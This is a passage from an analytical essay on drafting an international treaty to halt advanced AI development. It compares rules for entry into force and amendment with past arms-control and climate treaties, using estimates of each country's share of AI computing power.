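| Nobody can make the two leaders surrender chips on withdrawal | Keep part of their chips in other countries from the start | Their companies and armed forces depend on foreign territory |

Retiring the largest models would put members on an equal footing without spreading anything dangerous, but nobody could verify that the models had been retired, and users would lose access to them. Licensing is easier to verify but would be reckless for a model like Mythos. A compromise might require owners to license only the models that the technical body had found safe and to stop running the rest. The most capable models would then be banned for everyone, as chemical weapons are, although their owners might still hide a copy.

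Amendments present a harder choice between equality and speed. If members took two years to ratify each change to the thresholds, the computing needed for a given ability might fall ninefold in the meantime. The treaty could instead let the technical body lower a limit immediately, as the draft's thirty-day emergency rule already does, and the change would stand unless a majority of members objected. Raising a limit, or authorising a run above it, would need the approval of two thirds of all members, including the United States and China.

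This rule would be a small burden on the two leaders as long as they wanted the ban, and it would stop them from resuming on their own, the outcome other states have the most reason to fear. But the ban might outlast the danger, because a group of small states could demand concessions before agreeing to lift it. The United States and China would foresee this when deciding whether to join.

The two-state council would be easier to accept if it were temporary. The treaty could provide for an elected council to take over at the draft's first review conference, three years after entry into force. The handover should be automatic, because a promise to reconsider later would be as open-ended as Article VI of the NPT. Washington and Beijing would probably want something in return, such as the right to keep their own inspectors at each other's sites after the handover.

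## Setting the entry rule for an AI prohibition: a worked example

An elected council could do nothing until the treaty was in force, and MIRI's draft mentions entry into force without setting a rule for it. The test ban's list of 44 states shows the harm a bad rule can do. The drafters of an AI ban must decide which states have to ratify before it takes effect, and that depends mostly on where the AI chips are.

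### Where the computing power is

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The American share is still growing and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Europe has roughly 5 per cent, according to *Compute Forecast* by Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios about Europe's future in AI. That leaves about 13 per cent for everyone else. These figures come from different methods, so the calculations below are approximate.

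Few other countries have nearly as much AI computing power. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together seem to have less than one Amazon site in Indiana, and Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major known site in operation. The computing used to train the most advanced models is even more concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all of the estimated total in a chart by the writer Dror Poleg.

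Chip production is distributed differently, with TSMC in Taiwan at its centre. In 2026 China's main producer, Huawei, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia sells. Epoch AI thinks this figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

### Any 65 states

The simplest choice is to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention and let the ban take effect after 65 ratifications. No state could block it alone, because 129 of the United Nations' 193 members would have to stay out to keep the ban from taking effect.

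But only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power that advanced AI needs, and more than 150 have none, according to Oxford research cited by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The ban could therefore enter into force without covering any of these data centres. Even if every state except the United States and China joined, it would cover about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The ban would resemble the nuclear ban treaty, whose members had already given up what that treaty forbids.

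An entry rule that only counts ratifications can still put pressure on states that haven't joined, as the chemical convention's start date did on the US Senate. For an AI ban, the pressure would have to come from countries that supply the chip industry. The Netherlands is the only source of the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korea makes much of the advanced memory. If both were among the 65 ratifying states and stopped selling to outsiders, neither leader could easily expand. But this is a remote possibility, because both are American allies and would be cutting off their best customers.

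Waiting for a set number of ratifications is also slow. The chemical convention and the test ban each took about four years to collect 65. If training methods keep improving at the current pace, a limit written at the start would be 81 times too loose by then.

### A list made by a formula

A drafter who wants the capable states in the treaty from the start could require ratification by every state that hosts at least, say, 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power before the treaty takes effect. The United States would be on the list by any measure, but China's inclusion would depend on how computing power is measured.

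| What is counted | China's share | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 18% | 何 |
| Performance of large clusters, May 2025 | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Electrical power | 11.5% | Europe 2031 |
| Performance of chips acquired since 2022 | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of chips held now | About 5% | Europe 2031 |

Chinese chips are weaker and use more electricity, so China looks larger when measured in chips or megawatts than in computing power. The data are also poor. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power. A government could hide chips to stay off such a list or exaggerate its holdings to get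 onto it.

The formula also needs a rule for assigning computing power to states. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. They are now building abroad, and an Emirati company, G42, plans to run a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in partnership with several American companies. Counting by location would credit that campus to the United Arab Emirates, while counting by ownership might credit much of it to the United States.

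Lowering the threshold brings in more states and causes more arguments. Suppose it were 1 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity in 2031. Europe 2031 forecasts a total of about 370 gigawatts by then. The table shows the largest projects now announced in each country, and Europe 2031's forecast for France, as shares of that total.

| State | Gigawatts | Share of 370 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 7.8 | 2.1% |
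| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 1.35% |
| India | 5 | 1.35% |
| South Korea | 4 | 1.08% |
| Canada | 3.6 | 0.97% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 | 0.95% |
| Brazil | 2.5 | 0.68% |

India would again hold a veto over a treaty it might dislike, and Canada and Saudi Arabia would miss the cutoff for one by at most 0.05 percentage points. Many of these projects will shrink or never be built, so the real list would differ, but its cutoff would be just as arbitrary. Directly copying the test ban's reactor rule would be worse, because requiring every country with data centres for advanced AI to ratify would give 32 governments a veto.

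Any list also goes out of date quickly. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grows at that rate, it will be more than six times as large after two years, and over four fifths of it will have been added after the list was written.

### Fifty-five states and 55 per cent

To take effect, the Paris climate agreement of 2015 needed ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. The negotiators fixed each country's share in a table when they adopted the text, so the target could not change while governments were deciding. The agreement met both conditions on 5 October 2016, less than ten months after its adoption, and took effect on 4 November.

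The rule worked partly because no single country had a large enough share of emissions to block entry into force. China had about 20 per cent in that table and the United States about 18. If both had refused, the rest of the world, with 62 per cent, could still have reached the required 55, though only just.

Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, shows how a state can gain a veto after a treaty is agreed. To enter into force, the protocol needed 55 parties, including industrial countries that accounted for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had 36 per cent and Russia 17. Neither could block the treaty alone, but once President Bush rejected it in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach 55 per cent without Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

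A state can block a share threshold alone if its own share is more than 100 per cent minus the threshold. For a 55 per cent threshold, that means more than 45 per cent. No country has that large a share of emissions, but the United States has 72 per cent of AI computing power. The table applies this test to other thresholds, using shares of 72 per cent for the United States, 10 for China and 18 for everyone else.

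| Share required | Who could block alone | Possible without the United States? | Possible without China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18% | Nobody | Yes, and without China too | Yes |
| 19 to 28% | Nobody | Yes, if China joins | Yes |
| 29 to 90% | United States | No | Yes |
| 91 to 95% | United States, China | No | No |

If copied directly, the Paris rule would let an AI ban take effect once the United States and 54 countries with no advanced chips had ratified it. American companies would then have to stop the banned work while Chinese companies continued. The United States would be the only country able to block the ban by itself, but the rule would not protect it from being bound before China, so no American government would ratify until China had.

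Raising the requirement to 91 per cent would prevent the ban from taking effect without both leaders, but states holding half of the remaining 18 points would also have to join. Europe and a few Gulf and Asian states could delay the ban together, although none could do so alone. Lowering the requirement to 28 per cent would remove every veto, but the ban might then not cover the country with most of the chips. A threshold based on shares can spread power over a treaty among many states only if what it measures is already spread among them.

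The Paris rule also applied only once, to bring the agreement into force. The United States has since left twice, and the agreement remains in force for the others. By default under the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force. An AI ban that depended on two states would therefore need a clause saying what happens if either leaves.

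### Leaders first

The fourth possibility is for the ban to take effect when the United States and China have both ratified, which would cover 82 per cent of AI computing power. Other states would have time to join, and the ban would bind each one as it did. If too few joined, the limits on the United States and China could lapse.

Scher and colleagues also propose stages, but they phase in the duties, starting with transparency and confidence-building and ending with the full ban. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on gases that destroy the ozone layer, is a closer precedent for staging by country because it let developing countries postpone its controls for ten years. Giving latecomers more time reverses the order of the NPT, which bound the states without nuclear weapons first.

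Ten years would be far too long for AI. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke cites a gap of about seven months in 2026. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from ASI.

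If those guesses are right, an American ban that began before China's would have to lapse within months, which is hardly worth the trouble. A joint ban could last about two years while the two countries waited for everyone else to join. The chemical convention took twice that long to reach 65 ratifications, but the two leaders would not need that many. If they required states holding half of the remaining 18 points to join, Europe and a handful of others would be enough.

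An automatic lapse has serious drawbacks. Finke points out that when a ban has a fixed expiry date, developers who expect it to end can spend the last months preparing to expand, and interested parties will concentrate their lobbying on that date. A lapse would also reward states that stayed out in order to end the ban. It would be safer for the limits to continue unless the members vote to suspend them.

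The table compares the rules, using the same shares.

| Rule | Who must ratify | Who could block alone | Start without the United States? | Start without China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 65 states | Nobody in particular | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Every state with 10% of computing power | United States; China by some measures | Each listed state | No | By some measures |
| Every state with data centres for advanced AI | 32 states | Any of the 32 | No | No |
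| 55 states with 55% of computing power | United States and any 54 others | United States | No | Yes |
| Leaders first | United States and China | Either | No | No |

### What the economists' models assume

Economists have studied entry rules mostly for environmental treaties, where every country benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it joins. A simple model has ten identical countries. Restraint costs a country 4 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1.

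Without an entry rule, no country restrains itself, because each would lose 4 to gain 1. Suppose the treaty takes effect only once five countries have joined, and four already have. The fifth would gain 5 and lose 4 by joining, and would get nothing by staying out, so it joins. A sixth would lose 4 to gain an extra 1, so membership stops at five.

| Members required | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
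|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | No outsiders |

The best rule for the ten countries as a group is that all of them must join, since each then knows that its refusal would keep the treaty from taking effect. The test ban's list of required states follows the same logic, which failed there because real governments don't behave like the ten identical countries.

In a 2009 paper, Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice model countries that choose a treaty's entry rule. The countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to join, and then decide how much to do. Some countries join and others don't, and the minimum keeps the treaty in place. This helps explain why governments that don't intend to join may still vote for an entry rule.

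The result in favour of requiring every state to ratify depends on each being known to want the treaty. Suppose instead that each state has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing whatever happens. The chance that every state on the list ratifies is then about 10 per cent for a list of 44, 19 per cent for 32 and 90 per cent for two. Jane Black, Maurice Levi and David de Meza studied a similar problem in 1993, in which countries know their own benefit from a treaty but not the others'. A drafter who is unsure which states want the treaty has to weigh the pressure a strict rule puts on each state to ratify against the chance that one will refuse regardless.

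The model also assumes that nobody will relax the rule. If nine countries have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine can get 5 each by going ahead without it, and the refuser gets 9 instead of 6. A country that expects the others to go ahead therefore does better by refusing. Adding a waiver to an entry rule weakens it, unless the refuser loses something by being left out, such as access to chips.

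AI also fits the model badly because, if Scher and colleagues are right about ASI, a single outsider that builds it would cancel everyone else's effort. One polluter doesn't do that, and outsiders enjoy cleaner air when others cut pollution. A government that agrees with Scher and colleagues might refuse to ratify only because it fears a rival would carry on, and a rule that binds neither until both have ratified removes most of that fear. A government that expects to control ASI has a reason to stay outside, and no entry rule will change its mind without trade limits or threats behind it.

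### Keeping the list and limiting the veto

Requiring certain listed states to ratify before the treaty takes effect acknowledges their importance, since the treaty would be pointless without them, and protects each from being bound while a rival is free. This protection inevitably gives each listed state some veto, but a drafter can keep the list short and put a time limit on the delay.

For an AI ban, the list should probably name only the United States and China. A formula that selected the same two would look more neutral, but it would lead to arguments over percentages and might exclude China by accident. Naming the two states would give them no extra rights once the treaty was in force, but other states might still resent the recognition, as some did when Britain's proposal singled out the threshold states. They would have more reason for resentment if the two also kept their permanent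 seats on the draft's council.

The entry clause could then read roughly as follows.

- The treaty takes effect 90 days after the United States and China have both ratified, and binds each other state when it ratifies.
- Owners may keep only the models they had trained by the day the text was adopted.
- If either named state has not ratified after eighteen months, the states that have ratified meet. They may waive its ratification by a two-thirds vote, but the waiver binds only those that vote for it.
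- Two years after the treaty takes effect, the members review who has joined. The limits continue unless two thirds of the members, including both named states, vote to suspend them.

The second provision keeps a slow entry rule from encouraging companies to rush their training. If owners could keep whatever they had trained by the day the treaty took effect, every company would try to finish the largest model it could before then, and a government could give its companies more time by ratifying late. The NPT's cut-off date also came before the treaty opened for signature.

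The treaty must include the waiver from the start, because adding one later would require unanimity, as it does for the test ban. Each state would agree to the voting rule by ratifying. The vote would not force China to stop training while the United States continued, since China could vote against and remain unbound. It would let willing states set up the inspectors and the trade limits without waiting another thirty years, and a later American or Chinese government could join a working treaty. A ban among the willing states would still cover at most 28 per cent of the world's computing power if the United States stayed out, or 90 per cent if China did. If China stayed out, the United States would have to decide whether to give up a lead of some seven months, and it would almost certainly decline.

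The waiver would be more useful if a third state joined the list. By 2031 India or the United Arab Emirates may have enough chips for the two leaders to want its ratification too. The drafters could allow such additions before entry into force, but only with the consent of the state concerned, to avoid listing a state over its objection, as the test ban treaty did with India in 1996.

Even if the entry rule named only the United States and China, each could wait for the other to ratify first, as China does over the test ban. They solved this problem for the Paris agreement by joining on the same day, 3 September 2016. President Obama joined without a Senate vote. That would be much harder to do with a treaty that stops American companies from training large models, so 34 senators could probably keep the treaty from taking effect.
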